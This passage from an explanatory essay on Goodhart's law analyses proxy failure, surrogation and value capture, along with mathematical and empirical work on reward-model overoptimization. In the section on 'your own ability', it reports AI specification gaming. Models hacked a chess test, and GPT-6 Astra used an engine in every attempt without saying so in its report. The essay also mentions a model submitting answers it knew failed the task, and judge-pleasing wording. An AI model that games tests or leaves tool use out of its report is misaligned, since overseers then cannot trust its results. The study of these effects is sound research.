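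Neth thinks the results create a dilemma for decision theory, which recommends choosing whatever maximizes a utility function, a numerical measure of how good each outcome is. A function that captures everything a person values is too complicated to write down and use. A narrow one, such as money, is usable, but maximizing it eventually leads to failure under the balance conditions.

One might reply that nobody has to write down a utility function, because decision theorists have proved that anyone whose preferences satisfy certain consistency rules behaves as if maximizing one. For example, if you prefer a to b and b to c, you must also prefer a to c. Neth answers that these rules give very little guidance, since an AI system could satisfy all of them and still kill everyone.

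Neth concludes that procedures that maximize some function of outcomes, including cost-benefit analysis and the metrics effective altruists use to compare charities, are often self-defeating in the long run. His argument is strongest against someone who fixes one measure and pursues it without limit. A transport department that uses cost-benefit analysis to choose among four bridge designs is far from doing that, and Neth allows that proxies may be fine for people who limit how hard they optimize, change the proxy over time, or stop when things get worse.

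### Time, shared resources and uncertainty

The theorem describes where the process ends, but not how long it takes. A planner might reach the worst state in a week or not come close within a lifetime. Progress toward the goal might continue for most of that time or reverse from the first day. Neth grants all this, but thinks it would be foolish to hope that proxies won't fail until after we are all dead. Finding the turning point for a particular proxy takes statistical assumptions or measured curves, which the model doesn't provide.

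A flawed reward can also slow progress long before it is pursued far enough to fail. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (2026) describes how a moderate reward for a poor but common answer can stall a model's training near that answer, even if the reward is too low to cause reward hacking.

The assumption that every feature uses up resources may matter more than the time scale. Some omitted features help to produce the proxy. A call center that counts only answered calls gains nothing by depriving its staff of all sleep, because exhausted people answer fewer calls. It may leave them more tired than they would like, but it won't reduce their rest to the minimum. The proof fails here because it assumes that lowering an omitted feature frees resources. It better describes cases such as Neth's, in which every gain in one feature eventually requires a loss in another.

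The model is also limited to proxies that leave something out. *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues, 2026) studies proxies that include every feature but weigh them wrongly. Pursuing such a proxy can lead anywhere on the frontier of possible states, where no feature can rise without another falling. In the happiness example, the corner with no beauty is on that frontier, and a planner who pursues 20x + y still ends up there. A proxy of 2x + y, which counts happiness twice, is much less harmful. It leads to about (3.74, 2.74), whose value of 6.47 is 0.17 below the best. Including a feature with roughly the right weight therefore protects most of its value in this case.

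A proxy can also match the true objective almost everywhere and still lead to disaster. Cross and colleagues describe an agent that controls two railroad switches with four possible settings. It values three of them exactly as people do, but gives the highest score to the fourth, which makes two trains crash. They prove that if states vary continuously, any test of average accuracy that allows some error, however small, will pass some proxies this harmful. They acknowledge that their results don't show how likely training is to produce one.

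Neth's version mostly leaves out uncertainty, although he suggests treating each feature as an expected value, its average over the possible outcomes. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, include uncertainty from the start. In their model, the designer doesn't know which outcomes the system will be able to bring about, so the proxy has to identify good outcomes for many different circumstances. They also assume that ignorant behavior is fairly harmless, while expert pursuit of a random objective is usually disastrous. For example, a robot with untrained controls falls over, but a superintelligent robot with a random objective might rearrange the world.

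Under these assumptions, a capable enough system does worse by maximizing a fixed proxy than by acting in ignorance, unless the proxy carries a great deal of information about the goal. In their simplest case, the minimum is

information ≥ D / p

Here p is the chance that any given outcome is achievable, and D measures, in bits, how far the designer's target success rate exceeds the rate from pursuing a random objective. Suppose 1% of outcomes are safe, the designer wants a safe result half the time, and p is one in a million. Then D is about 2.3 bits, and the proxy must contain at least 2.3 million bits, or about 0.3 megabytes.

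That is no more data than a small photograph contains. Marklund and colleagues expect the amount to be far larger in practice, because they think describing a single outcome for a coding agent might take terabytes and a designer might need to cover millions or billions of outcomes. Their main theorem also assumes that knowing the value of one outcome reveals nothing about the value of any other. They extend it to groups of outcomes with the same value and argue that such grouping is unlikely to help much, but they leave more realistic kinds of generalization to future work. A person who knows that one blackout is bad can infer a lot about other blackouts, so the amount of information a designer actually needs could be much smaller.

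They also prove that limited optimization can be useful. Under a mild condition, even a little information lets some proxy beat ignorant behavior, as long as the system doesn't pursue that proxy too hard. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) likewise warns against concluding that every proxy becomes harmful or that stronger optimization always hurts the goal.

The claim that any incomplete proxy fails is therefore too broad. It holds when the omitted features matter, compete with the proxy for resources and can fall far enough, and when nothing stops the optimization first. In all of these models, the goal also stays fixed while someone pursues the proxy. Happiness and beauty count equally throughout Neth's example, even though the planner attends to only one of them.

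## The view that measuring changes the goal, or that no fixed goal existed

A planner who pursues happiness for long enough may stop caring about beauty. In Neth's example, moving from 3 units each of happiness and beauty to 4.25 units of happiness and no beauty is a loss of 1.75 by the original goal. If the planner now wants only happiness, the same move is a gain of 1.25, and the planner has no reason to regret it or stop.

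Some critics of the idea of a fixed goal argue that using a measure changes what people want, or at least what they believe will get them what they want. Others argue that goals such as education and justice were never definite enough for a proxy to depart from them.

### Mistaking the measure for the aim

Strategic Finance's *let me explain!* describes a company that judges its IT technicians by the number of help requests they close per shift. The technicians pick the easy requests and leave the hard ones waiting, sometimes for weeks. They are gaming the measure if they know that this is bad service, but it is surrogation if they come to believe that closing many requests is good service.

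In *Lost in Translation*, Choi, Hecht and Tayler (2012) named surrogation and tested how pay affects it. They thought it happened because people swap a hard question for an easier one. For example, a manager can read a survey score more easily than judge how satisfied customers are. They predicted that managers would be most prone to surrogation when their pay depended on a single measure of a strategic aim, and less prone when it depended on several. Two experiments supported this. The tendency also persisted when the experimenters removed the incentive and when pursuing the measure meant giving up money, so self-interest can't be the whole explanation.

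Self-interest is hard to exclude, though, as a later experiment shows. Akinyele (2019), in *The Effects of Incentive Systems and Organizational Culture on Strategy Surrogation*, asked 80 online workers to imagine running a city's water treatment plant. They chose among nine cheaper ways of treating the water that were all within the acceptable range but might reduce its quality. Half received a fixed payment worth $5, and the others received 20% of the plant's savings. Higher choices on the nine-point scale counted as more surrogation, and the average was 4.56 on fixed pay and 6.98 on performance pay. Telling participants that the city council was rigid or flexible made no significant difference.

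Akinyele interprets the gap between the pay schemes as surrogation. But participants who received a share of the savings earned more by saving more, so they could have understood that the city wanted safe water and still pursued savings for the money.

Strategic Finance describes an experiment in which the accounting researcher Jeremiah Bentley separated the two. Experienced chess players saw boards with the material count, the crude measure that Shannon's program relied on, and bet on which side would win. In some games one side was ahead because it had more pieces, and in others because its pieces were better placed. In one pair of games, a chess engine rated the advantages almost equally, at 4.34 and 4.36, but the material counts were 4 and 0. A good player should bet about the same on both. Bentley therefore measured bias as the average bet on games with a material advantage minus the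 average bet on those with a positional one.

The players judged ten boards in each of three phases:

- They first bet for themselves.
- They then bet for a boss, who divided a bonus among four players. The boss saw the bets and the material counts, but not the boards or the results.
- Finally, they bet for themselves again.

All the players wrote a few sentences explaining each bet, but only one group knew that the boss would read them. In that group, the bias toward material hardly changed. In the other group, it rose when the boss took over and didn't fall back to its earlier level afterward, even though the players no longer had anyone to impress. Writing an explanation wasn't enough to prevent the increase. The players apparently needed to know that they could justify a bet that looked bad on the material count.

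This is better evidence of surrogation than Akinyele's result, but it doesn't show that the players' goal changed, since they still wanted to win their bets. They seem to have changed their estimate of how well material predicts a win, or perhaps just got into the habit of looking at material first. And because they judged the ten boards soon afterward, the result can't show whether the bias would last a month.

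Managers may come to treat a measure as the goal even when their pay doesn't depend on it. *Surrogation*, the abstract of a talk at Erasmus University, reports that giving managers a measure was enough to produce this effect.

*Does counting change what counts?* (Chang, Kirgios and colleagues, 2024) reports a related effect in 21 experiments with more than 23,000 participants. In one experiment, 1,000 people chose between an expensive hotel with a high rating and a cheaper one with a lower rating. Half saw the ratings as numbers and the prices as rows of cash symbols, and the rest saw the prices as numbers and the ratings as rows of stars. Among people who saw numerical ratings, 51.6% chose the expensive hotel, compared with 33.0% of those who saw numerical prices.

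Putting a number on an attribute didn't seem to change how important people considered it. In a separate experiment about choosing a restaurant, Chang and colleagues asked participants whether cost or travel time mattered more. Cost was the choice of 72.4% of those who saw cost as a number and 76.4% of those who saw travel time as a number, a difference that was not statistically significant. But when other participants chose between the restaurants, putting a number on the cost shifted their choices toward the cheaper one. Chang and colleagues attribute this to the ease of comparing numbers, and the effect was weaker when the numbers were harder to process. People's choices can therefore shift toward the option that does better on the quantified attribute while their stated priorities stay the same.

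Managers may be better at remembering the goal if they chose it. *Strategy Selection, Surrogation, and Strategic Performance Measurement Systems* (Choi, Hecht and Tayler, 2013) reports less surrogation among managers who chose the strategy themselves. To the researchers' surprise, deliberating about the strategy without choosing it didn't help.

### Value capture

The philosopher C. Thi Nguyen makes a stronger claim, that metrics can replace people's values, which he calls value capture. The Inexact Sciences' *Surrogation*, an essay that quotes his work at length, describes the process. A person with rich and subtle values encounters a simplified version of them, often a number, and starts to reason from it and be motivated by it, and their life gets worse. A technician who closes easy requests for the bonus and complains about it at home has not undergone value capture, but one who goes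 home happy because the number was high may have.

Nguyen thinks games show why it is tempting to adopt a measure as a goal. In ordinary life, people have to make painful comparisons between many values, and they often struggle to tell how well they are doing. A game has a clear goal and a clear score, and players adopt that goal only while they play. Citation counts can give scholars the same clarity about their careers, but a career lasts much longer than a game. Nguyen allows that nobody may have intended citation counts to change scholars' goals. Universities may have adopted them because large institutions need figures they can add up and compare across departments.

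C. Thi Nguyen considers value capture a loss because a metric is only a simplified, portable version of something larger and subtler. People also pursue a metric more eagerly because it is clear, so they may work harder at the wrong target than they ever did at the right one.

Value capture, by definition, makes a person's life worse. Someone who benefits from adopting a simpler goal therefore doesn't count as a case of it, so the theory can't be used to work out how often simplification does harm. It is also unclear which values we should use to judge whether a life has become worse. Suppose a man joins a choir to meet people and after a few years cares mostly about singing in tune. He leaves his friendly choir for a stricter one, where he makes fewer friends. Whether he is worse off depends on whether we judge the move by his original aim or his present one. People's values change throughout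 their lives, and the earlier ones don't automatically have more authority.

Ainslie's question about whether a preference lasts helps somewhat here, since a scholar who chases citations and later regrets it clearly has grounds for complaint. But Nguyen is more worried about the scholar who never regrets it. His argument seems strongest when the new value comes from an institution's record-keeping, because a scholar who comes to care about citations may have learned only how universities keep count, whereas the singer has learned something about music. None of the experiments above followed people long enough to test whether their values changed in this way, so the case for value capture depends mainly on examples that many people will recognize.

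An institution's goals can also change without anyone changing their mind. The Inexact Sciences argues that rewarding a measure discourages people who care about the original aim, some of whom leave, and promotes those who pursue the measure. If the people promoted later choose the next measures, the institution's priorities may change.

### Goals too vague to betray

A commentary on John and colleagues' article argues that the problem often lies in the goal. The commentator, a social psychologist, accepts that the idea of proxy failure suits goals people can test physically, such as establishing that someone has died, and goals that depend on fixed rules, such as checkmate. But in the commentator's view, no single standard could express the whole idea of liberty, justice or safety, so people have translated each into many proxies. They go wrong when they treat one official standard as the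 only possible one.

On this reading, the tail bounty in Hanoi was part of an impossible project to build an ideal France in the tropics by exploiting the local population. Residents who gamed the bounty were keeping everyone satisfied under demands that nobody could meet. The commentator supports this reading with an experiment in which participants could misreport a coin flip to earn money. They did so when the instructions seemed arbitrary, but not when they were clear and the procedure was fair.

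The commentary also disputes the idea that competition eventually eliminates institutions with bad proxies. People can observe religious rites without being holy, yet churches have lasted for many centuries. Loose proxies may even help institutions survive by letting people live with ideals that would otherwise be too demanding.

These are good reasons to ask what an institution really wanted, as Kerr also recommended, but they are a weaker defense of the proxies. Whatever the French hoped to build in Hanoi, they also wanted fewer rats, and releasing tailless rats to breed served neither purpose. Similarly, a church can last without making its members holy, so its survival doesn't show that it achieves that aim.

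A vague goal can still rule some outcomes out. Suppose people can't agree how much beauty matters in Neth's example, but they do agree that a unit of it is worth at least half a unit of happiness and at most two. The goal is then x + wy, where w, the weight on beauty, can be anything from 0.5 to 2. The states that the planner passes through have these values:

| Happiness and beauty | w = 0.5 | w = 1 | w = 2 |
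|---|---|---|---|
| Start: 3 and 3 | 4.5 | 6 | 9 |
| Spare resources spent: 3.58 and 3 | 5.08 | 6.58 | 9.58 |
| Beauty cut to 2: 4 and 2 | 5 | 6 | 8 |
| Beauty cut to 0: 4.25 and 0 | 4.25 | 4.25 | 4.25 |

Spending the spare resources is an improvement whichever weight is right. Cutting beauty to 2 leaves the planner better off than at the start if w is below 1 and worse off if it is above 1, so people can reasonably disagree about it. But the final state is worse than the start at every weight in the range. Someone would prefer it only if they thought a unit of beauty was worth less than about 0.42 units of happiness. The proxy has therefore failed by then, even if the exact goal is unsettled. This fits Neth's point that his conditions need only a ranking of states, which can leave some pairs unranked.

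Parents may disagree about whether a school that improves reading by cutting music has done well, and the question may have no right answer. They can still agree that a school has failed if it raises its scores by handing out the answers before the exam.

### What counts as "your own ability"

The same dispute arises over AI systems that win tests in unexpected ways. In *Demonstrating specification gaming in reasoning models*, Bondarenko, Volk and colleagues told language models to win against a chess engine. Reasoning models such as OpenAI's o3 often hacked the test unprompted, while some other models did so only after being told that normal play wouldn't work. In an online discussion of such tests, one participant objected that editing a game file isn't cheating in many ordinary circumstances.

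*Reward-Hacking is potentially ill-defined* (Hoang, 2026) examines how much the wording of such a test matters. Hoang repeated an earlier experiment in which OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra played a single game as White against a strong chess program. The instructions stated that the game would evaluate "your ability to play chess" and that only a win would score. Astra also had access to the chess engine Stockfish, which the instructions neither mentioned nor prohibited. It used Stockfish in all 20 attempts, winning 19 and drawing one, and never mentioned this in its final report.

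Hoang noticed that "your ability" could include available tools, especially for a model that OpenAI had trained to use them. He added a link to a file defining "your own ability" as what Astra could work out through its own knowledge, understanding and reasoning. In each of five new attempts, Astra read the file at the start, never used the engine, and lost the game.

He then looked for the smallest change that would have the same effect without prohibiting the engine. He tried 41 versions of the instructions three times each and gave the five most promising ones ten fresh attempts:

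| Change to the instructions | Attempts using the engine |
|---|---|
| "Your own reasoning" in place of "your ability" | 1 of 10 |
| Linked definition: "Own reasoning." | 0 of 10 |
| Linked definition: "Your own reasoning." | 0 of 10 |
| Linked definition: "Your own ability means reasoning." | 0 of 10 |
| Linked definition: "Your own knowledge." | 3 of 10 |

The ten fresh attempts matter because the best of 41 versions could have done well in three attempts by luck. Ten is still a small sample, since a model that used the engine a quarter of the time would avoid it in all ten attempts about 6% of the time. But the change from 20 out of 20 is too large to be chance.

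Hoang concludes that the original result is weaker evidence that Astra knowingly broke a rule, because Astra may have failed to infer the rule. On its Alignment Science Blog, Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, similarly distinguishes between a model that makes an ordinary mistake and one that understands the conflict with its operator and goes ahead anyway, and the two cases need different safeguards.

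The wording tests don't establish which of these happened with Astra. A model that had misread "your ability" would stop using the engine once it saw the definition, but so would a model that had understood the test all along and took the definition as a sign that its grader would disapprove of the engine. Astra's silence about the engine is also inconclusive, because a player who thinks a tool is allowed may see no need to mention it.

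The phrase "your ability" is vague but not meaningless. The 19 wins were evidence of how well Astra could find and use tools, but the only chess ability they measured was Stockfish's. Hoang grants that a test of chess ability reasonably implies that the model should choose its own moves. Whether the test was meant to measure tool use or chess, Astra could have served its purpose by stating in its report that it had used the engine, so that readers could interpret the result correctly.

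In a comment on Hoang's post, Brendan Long pointed out that Hoang could keep trying different wordings until one worked. People who use AI for practical tasks need to know beforehand that it will do what they intended. For them, a model that works only when given exactly the right wording is risky, even if it never knowingly breaks a rule.

Ambiguity can excuse an agent only if the agent could have believed it was doing what the user wanted. Ambiguity therefore can't explain cases in which a language model acknowledges that its answer fails the task and submits it anyway.

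## How much optimization a proxy can bear

The theorem about omitted features describes the end result of pursuing a proxy, but most people stop long before that and need to know how far they can go before the goal begins to suffer. This depends largely on the kind of error in the proxy. A bathroom scale whose readings vary by a kilo either way is still useful to a dieter, but one that reads low whenever someone leans on the sink will soon mislead anyone who badly wants to see a low number.

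### Four ways a proxy can lose the goal

Manheim and Garrabrant distinguish four mechanisms that weaken the connection between a proxy and a goal, which they call regressional, extremal, causal and adversarial.

Regressional failure comes from noise. *Embedded Agency* (2019) gives the example of drafting basketball players by height alone. Tall people tend to be better at basketball, but the tallest candidate is probably not the best player, because ability also depends on many other things. Picking the top scorer on an imperfect measure partly selects for error that happens to raise the score. Manheim and Garrabrant think this is unavoidable with any inexact measure.

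Extremal failure happens when selection leads to cases outside the range in which people observed the connection between the proxy and the goal. A wind gauge may read too low in winds faster than it was built for, so the damage at its highest readings is worse than past readings would suggest. A simplified rule can fail in the same way. A gardener who has only used small amounts of fertilizer may see growth rise in a straight line and wrongly expect ten times the fertilizer to give ten times the growth. *Embedded Agency* considers regressional failure easier to handle, because a planner can discount high scores for noise. Extremal failure is harder to anticipate because the behavior changes sharply.

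In causal failure, the planner's own action changes the connection between the proxy and the goal. Wind speed is a good guide to where to put a windmill, but enough windmills in one area will change the wind. A teacher who changes grades in the register raises the grades without changing how much the students have learned.

Adversarial failure requires someone else with a different goal, as Hanoi's rat farmers had. Manheim and Garrabrant cite a similar but less certain story about a bounty on cobras in British India. Even without a bounty, an adversary can learn which measure an official will use and make sure the high-scoring options are ones the adversary wants.

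### Ordinary noise

Regressional failure is simple enough to calculate. Write the proxy as

M = G + e

where G is the goal and e is the error. Suppose that G and e are independent, so an option's quality reveals nothing about its error. Suppose also that both follow a normal distribution, the familiar bell curve, with a mean of zero. Their standard deviations, σG and σe, describe how widely they spread. An option that scores M = m then has an expected goal of

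m·σG² / (σG² + σe²)

If the goal and the error have equal spreads, an option with M = 3 has an expected goal of 3 × 1/(1 + 1) = 1.5, so on average half of its score is error. If the error's spread is twice the goal's, the expected goal is 3 × 1/(1 + 4) = 0.6.

Part of this difference arises because a noisier proxy produces high scores more often. When both spreads are 1, about one option in 59 scores 3 or more. When the error's spread is 2, about one in 11 does. Selecting only the top one in 59 would then require a score of about 4.7, at which the expected goal is 0.95. Noise therefore makes selection less effective, but a higher score still implies a higher expected goal at every level.

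Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, dropped the assumption of independence while keeping the normal distributions. If a is the variance of the goal (its standard deviation squared), b the variance of the error and c their covariance, which measures how far they rise and fall together, the expected goal among options scoring above a high bar m is about

m·(a + c) / (a + b + 2c)

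Suppose a goal has variance 4 and the proxy's error has variance 1. If the two are independent, raising the minimum proxy score by one point raises the goal by 0.8 points. The gain is 0.71 points if their covariance is 1, because the proxy then tends to overrate good options, and a full point if their covariance is −1. Majka and El-Mhamdi proved that the goal keeps rising without limit as the minimum score rises, as long as the goal varies more than the error does. They call this outcome benign because the top-scoring options are all very good, even though the proxy eventually becomes almost useless for telling which of them is better.

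In a model like this, the expected value of the goal changes at the same rate at every proxy score. If it rises with the score at first, it keeps rising, so a rise followed by a fall requires some other kind of error.

### Rare but enormous errors

If two strangers have a combined height of four meters, each is probably about two meters tall, but if they have a combined fortune of a billion dollars, one of them probably has nearly all of it. Height has light tails, meaning that extreme values are vanishingly rare, while wealth has heavy tails, meaning that they are rare but much less so. A proxy score is also a sum of two parts, the value of the true goal and an error. When the error has much heavier tails than the goal, an extreme score is most likely due to an extreme error.

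Suppose a grading program is accurate, except that one answer in 10,000 triggers a fault that adds 20 points regardless of quality. Quality follows a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Over all answers, the correlation between score and quality is 0.98, which looks excellent. Now someone keeps only the answers above a minimum score:

| Minimum score | Average quality of the answers kept |
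|---|---|
| 2 | 2.36 |
| 3 | 3.06 |
| 4 | 1.02 |
| 5 | 0.01 |

Only about one answer in 3.5 million is good enough to score 5 without the fault. Nearly every answer that passes a minimum of 5 has triggered the fault, and these answers are no better than average. A minimum of 22 would begin to select for quality again, because the fault adds only 20 points. Errors with a truly heavy tail have no such limit on their size.

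El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, worked out several such cases, nearly all on the assumption that the goal and the error are independent. They looked at the correlation between proxy and goal among the top scorers:

- When both are normal, the correlation shrinks toward zero, but extremely slowly.
- When the goal lies between 0 and 1 and the error has an exponential distribution, with a tail somewhat thicker than the normal one, the average goal rises to a plateau. Stricter selection then neither helps nor hurts.
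- When the goal lies between 0 and 1 and the error follows a power law, with a much thicker tail, the average goal rises, then falls sharply, and ends where it would have been with no selection at all.
- When both follow power laws, the result depends on which tail is thicker. If the goal's is, the proxy works better and better.

The correlation turns negative in the power-law case because a worse option needs a larger error to pass the bar, and the larger a power-law error has to be, the more it tends to overshoot. In one example with the bar at 3, options with a true value of 0 that pass score 5 on average, while passing options with a true value of 1 score about 4.3.

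When a proxy's errors are thick-tailed, its correlation with the goal gives a rough rule for how selective a planner can safely be. With a correlation of 0.9, trouble can begin when the planner keeps fewer than about half the options. With 0.99, it can begin at the top 14%, and choosing the top 1% safely requires a correlation of 0.99995. For normal errors, El-Mhamdi and Hoang estimate that a proxy with a correlation of 0.99 stays informative until the planner keeps only about one option in 50 billion. Since the limits differ this much at the same correlation, a correlation measured over ordinary options can't by itself show how hard someone can safely optimize.

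Majka and El-Mhamdi sort the possible outcomes by what happens to the goal itself:

| Outcome | As selection on the proxy gets stricter |
|---|---|
| No Goodhart effect | The goal approaches its best value and the proxy stays informative |
| Benign | The goal approaches its best value, though the proxy becomes uninformative among top scorers |
| Weak | The goal stays below some level short of its best value |
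| Strong | The goal falls to its worst value |

El-Mhamdi and Hoang use "strong" for any negative correlation among top scorers, so their power-law case counts as strong by their definition but only weak in this table. Selection in that case eventually becomes useless, which leaves the result worse than if selection had stopped earlier but no worse than if it had never started.

The goal can generally fall to its worst value only if the error depends on the goal. Majka and El-Mhamdi constructed a case in which the worst options tend to have the largest errors, so nearly all options with very high scores are worth almost nothing. Surprisingly, the goal falls faster when the error's tail is lighter, because an extreme error is then even more likely to come from a bad option. El-Mhamdi and Hoang constructed a case in which the goal has no worst value and stricter selection lowers it without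 limit, even though the error averages zero and has the same variance at every level of the goal. Both results are existence proofs, and neither paper shows how common such errors are.

### Staying close to the starting policy

Developers of language models usually start with a model that already writes sensibly and penalize it during training for moving too far from that starting point. They measure the distance in nats, using the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which compares the probabilities that two models give to each output. For example, sampling answers from the starting model and returning only the top 1% gives a divergence of ln 100, or about 4.6 nats.

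Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) proved in *Catastrophic Goodhart* that this penalty may not protect the goal from a flawed reward if the reward has heavy tails. Suppose the starting policy produces an output with a reward above a million only once in 10¹⁸ attempts. A new policy that does so once in 10,000 attempts gains at least 100 in average reward, yet its divergence from the starting policy is only about 0.003 nats, because its other 9,999 outputs are the same as before. If the true goal has light tails, such a policy does almost no better on it than the starting one. The proof shows that these policies exist, but not that training finds them. Kwa and colleagues think training would more likely move far from the starting policy and perhaps improve results on the true goal too.

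If the goal and the error are independent and both have light tails, and the goal has no upper limit, then relaxing the penalty provably raises the goal without limit. Similarly, when a planner accepts anything above a threshold, independent errors with light enough tails let the goal grow without limit as the threshold rises, while errors with tails sufficiently heavier than the goal's leave it at its starting average.

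To see whether rewards have light or heavy tails, they examined two small open reward models. The rewards for 16,000 texts written by a chatbot were roughly normally distributed. They also searched for strings with unusually high rewards. The best one was so improbable that using it 1% of the time would increase the KL divergence by 13 nats and raise the average reward by less than 0.03. This suggests light tails, though nobody can search all possible texts, and later reward models may differ.

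Light-tailed errors don't guarantee that optimizing a proxy improves the goal unless the errors are also independent of true quality. Suppose a grader scores very good and very bad answers exactly, but the scores for middling answers vary widely around their true quality. The errors are normally distributed and average zero at every level of quality. The highest scores still go mostly to middling answers with large positive errors, so demanding a higher score doesn't lead to excellent answers. Kwa and colleagues suspect that real reward models violate independence, because experiments on language models had already found that performance on the true goal fell under optimization.

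### The curves that Gao and colleagues measured

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) reports the best-known of these experiments, which used models from the GPT-3 family. The researchers needed far more judgments than they could afford to buy from people, so they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters as the true judge. It compared pairs of answers, and they trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, to predict its choices. They then optimized language models against the small reward models and scored the results with the large one.

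They optimized in two ways. Best-of-n sampling generates n answers and keeps the one with the highest proxy score, and reinforcement learning trains the policy itself. In both cases the true judge's score rose at first and later fell, while the proxy score went on rising. With d as the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy, the fitted curves for the true gain R are

best-of-n: R = d(α − βd)

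reinforcement learning: R = d(α − β log d)

The coefficient α describes how quickly optimization helps at first, and β how quickly the benefit erodes. Both vary with the method and the reward model. If α were 1 and β were 0.2, best-of-n would reach its highest gain, 1.25, at d = 2.5. The gain would return to zero at d = 5, and beyond that the optimized answers would be worse than the originals. The curve for reinforcement learning peaks where log d = α/β − 1. This curve can't be right very close to d = 0, where its slope is infinite.

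Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using values of n up to 1,000, and it held when they checked it at values up to 60,000. They calculated the divergence as log n − (n − 1)/n, which gives about 0.6 nats for n = 4, 5.9 for n = 1,000 and 10 for n = 60,000. Because the divergence grows so slowly, best-of-n applies little optimization pressure for the number of samples it requires.

The gain eroded more slowly with larger proxy reward models. More training data also helped, but reward models trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were hardly better than chance. A larger language model gained less from the proxy because it started out better, but its true score peaked at almost the same distance from the starting policy. Reinforcement learning moved much further from that policy than best-of-n for the same benefit, so the two methods have different safe distances.

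OpenAI's 2022 post *Measuring Goodhart's law* reports that in tasks such as summarization, reinforcement learning could typically go about 10 nats before the true objective began to fall. It also reports that picking the best of just four answers made people like the results significantly more.

Gao and colleagues relate their curves to the four mechanisms. Independent normal noise can only make the true score rise more slowly than the proxy, so they attribute part of the gap between the two early slopes to regressional failure, and the later fall mainly to extremal failure. For example, longer answers may be better throughout the training data, so the reward model learns to favor length, and optimization then produces answers far longer than any in that data. Length could also lead to causal failure if informative answers merely happen to be long and padding adds no information. They saw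 no adversarial failure and think their models were too weak for it, but they warn that the curves might break down for models that can deliberately manipulate the proxy.

The true judge in this experiment was a model trained in much the same way as the proxies. It probably made similar mistakes, which might make the proxies look better than they would to a person. The experiment also couldn't detect any difference between what the judge preferred and what people want. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* cites similar declines in methods that use no separate reward model and instead train a language model directly on human comparisons.

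### Why progress can turn into decline

Karwowski, Bai and colleagues (2023), in *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, use geometry to explain why optimizing a proxy can first raise the true reward and then lower it. They represent each policy as a point whose coordinates record how often it takes each action in each situation, with later steps counting for less. The achievable points form a polytope, a flat-faced shape that can have many dimensions. A reward function corresponds to a direction, and a policy's total reward depends on how far its point lies in that direction. Training on a proxy roughly means moving the policy's point in the proxy's direction as directly as the polytope allows.

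Two dimensions are enough to show what can go wrong. Let the proxy be x + y and the goal x − y/2, and suppose x can't exceed 1 and y can't exceed 3. Starting from (0, 0), the most direct way to raise the proxy is to increase x and y equally:

| Point (x, y) | Proxy, x + y | Goal, x − y/2 |
|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 0 | 0 |
| (1, 1) | 2 | 0.5 |
| (1, 2) | 3 | 0 |
| (1, 3) | 4 | −0.5 |

At (1, 1) the path reaches a boundary. The planner can then raise the proxy further only by moving along the boundary and increasing y, which hurts the goal. The proxy and its errors have not changed, but the planner has run out of ways to improve the proxy that also improve the goal, as in the happiness example once the spare resources were gone.

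If the directions of the proxy and the goal are less than 90 degrees apart and training starts inside the shape, the first stretch of training always helps the goal. At each new wall, training may then turn in a direction that harms the goal. This risk is lower when the angle is small, and it grows as training continues because the remaining routes improve the proxy less and less for the same change in behavior.

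Karwowski and colleagues tested how often optimizing a proxy eventually makes the true reward fall, using small artificial tasks that included grids, branching trees and randomly generated environments. They drew pairs of reward functions at random and blended them to get proxies at various distances from the true reward. The true reward fell from an earlier peak in 19.3% of 30,400 data points. A stopping rule based on the angle prevented every such fall, but lost 10% to 44% of the reward on average. The results show that a flawed proxy can often be fully optimized without any decline in the true reward. The 19.3% is not an estimate for real projects, because engineers don't choose rewards at random and the tasks were tiny.

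### Newer measurements

Gao and colleagues found no clean formula for how the amount of data affects the curves. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, repeated the experiment with a true judge of 70 billion parameters and proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion. They sampled 600 answers to each of 1,000 prompts and trained the proxies on up to 300,000 comparisons. The true gain grew roughly in proportion to

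√min(log N, K)

where N is the number of comparisons and K is the KL divergence that the developers allow. The formula explained 97% to 99% of the variation, and it held for different sizes of proxy, with noisy judgments, and for two methods of optimization.

The square root and the logarithm both come from a simple model in which answers have independent, normally distributed values and the developer wants the best one. The best of 100 answers is on average 2.5 standard deviations above the mean, and the best of 10,000 is only 3.9 above. The developer learns about a limited number of answers from comparisons, so the comparisons support only a limited gain, however the developer uses them. Aouad and colleagues proved this upper limit and constructed a scheme that comes close to it.

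A developer should therefore let K grow with log N. A smaller K wastes information in the comparisons, and a larger one applies more optimization than the data can support. More data helps slowly, since going from 3,000 comparisons to 300,000 raises √log N by only about 25%. The formula levels off where Gao and colleagues found a decline, so it estimates how much gain the data can support but not how much harm comes from optimizing too far.

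*Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (Wahi, 2026) cites a 2025 analysis of best-of-n sampling that found four possible curves: the true reward may improve throughout, rise and then fall, fall from the start, or fall and then recover. A grader that gives every answer five points too many still ranks the answers perfectly, so optimizing its score does no damage.

Wahi also warns against treating distance from the starting policy as a measure of danger. A small change can exploit a grader flaw near the starting behavior, while a large one can lead to behavior the grader scores accurately. In one commercial system, an edit to a model's written instructions raised the share of its explanations that an automated judge approved from 23.1% to 80.0%. The model had adopted words the judge tended to approve, but it was no more precise at identifying defects than before. Performance on the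 true goal didn't fall, but the score alone would have suggested a huge improvement.

### Whether proxies are safe or doomed

Moderate optimization of a proxy often helps, as defenders of proxies argue. Choosing the best of four answers helps, and Gao and colleagues' curves all rise at first. But unlike a chess program or an agent with shaped rewards, a language model trained on a reward model gets no correction from the true objective. Its developers need another way to find the point where further optimization starts to do harm, and they can't infer it from a high correlation between the proxy and the objective on ordinary outputs.

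Not every incomplete proxy fails. John and colleagues' claim that selection pushes a proxy away from its goal holds up well if it means that top scores overstate performance on the goal, as they do with any independent normal noise. But performance on the goal doesn't necessarily get worse. With light-tailed, independent errors it can improve indefinitely, and in most of Karwowski and colleagues' tests it never declined.

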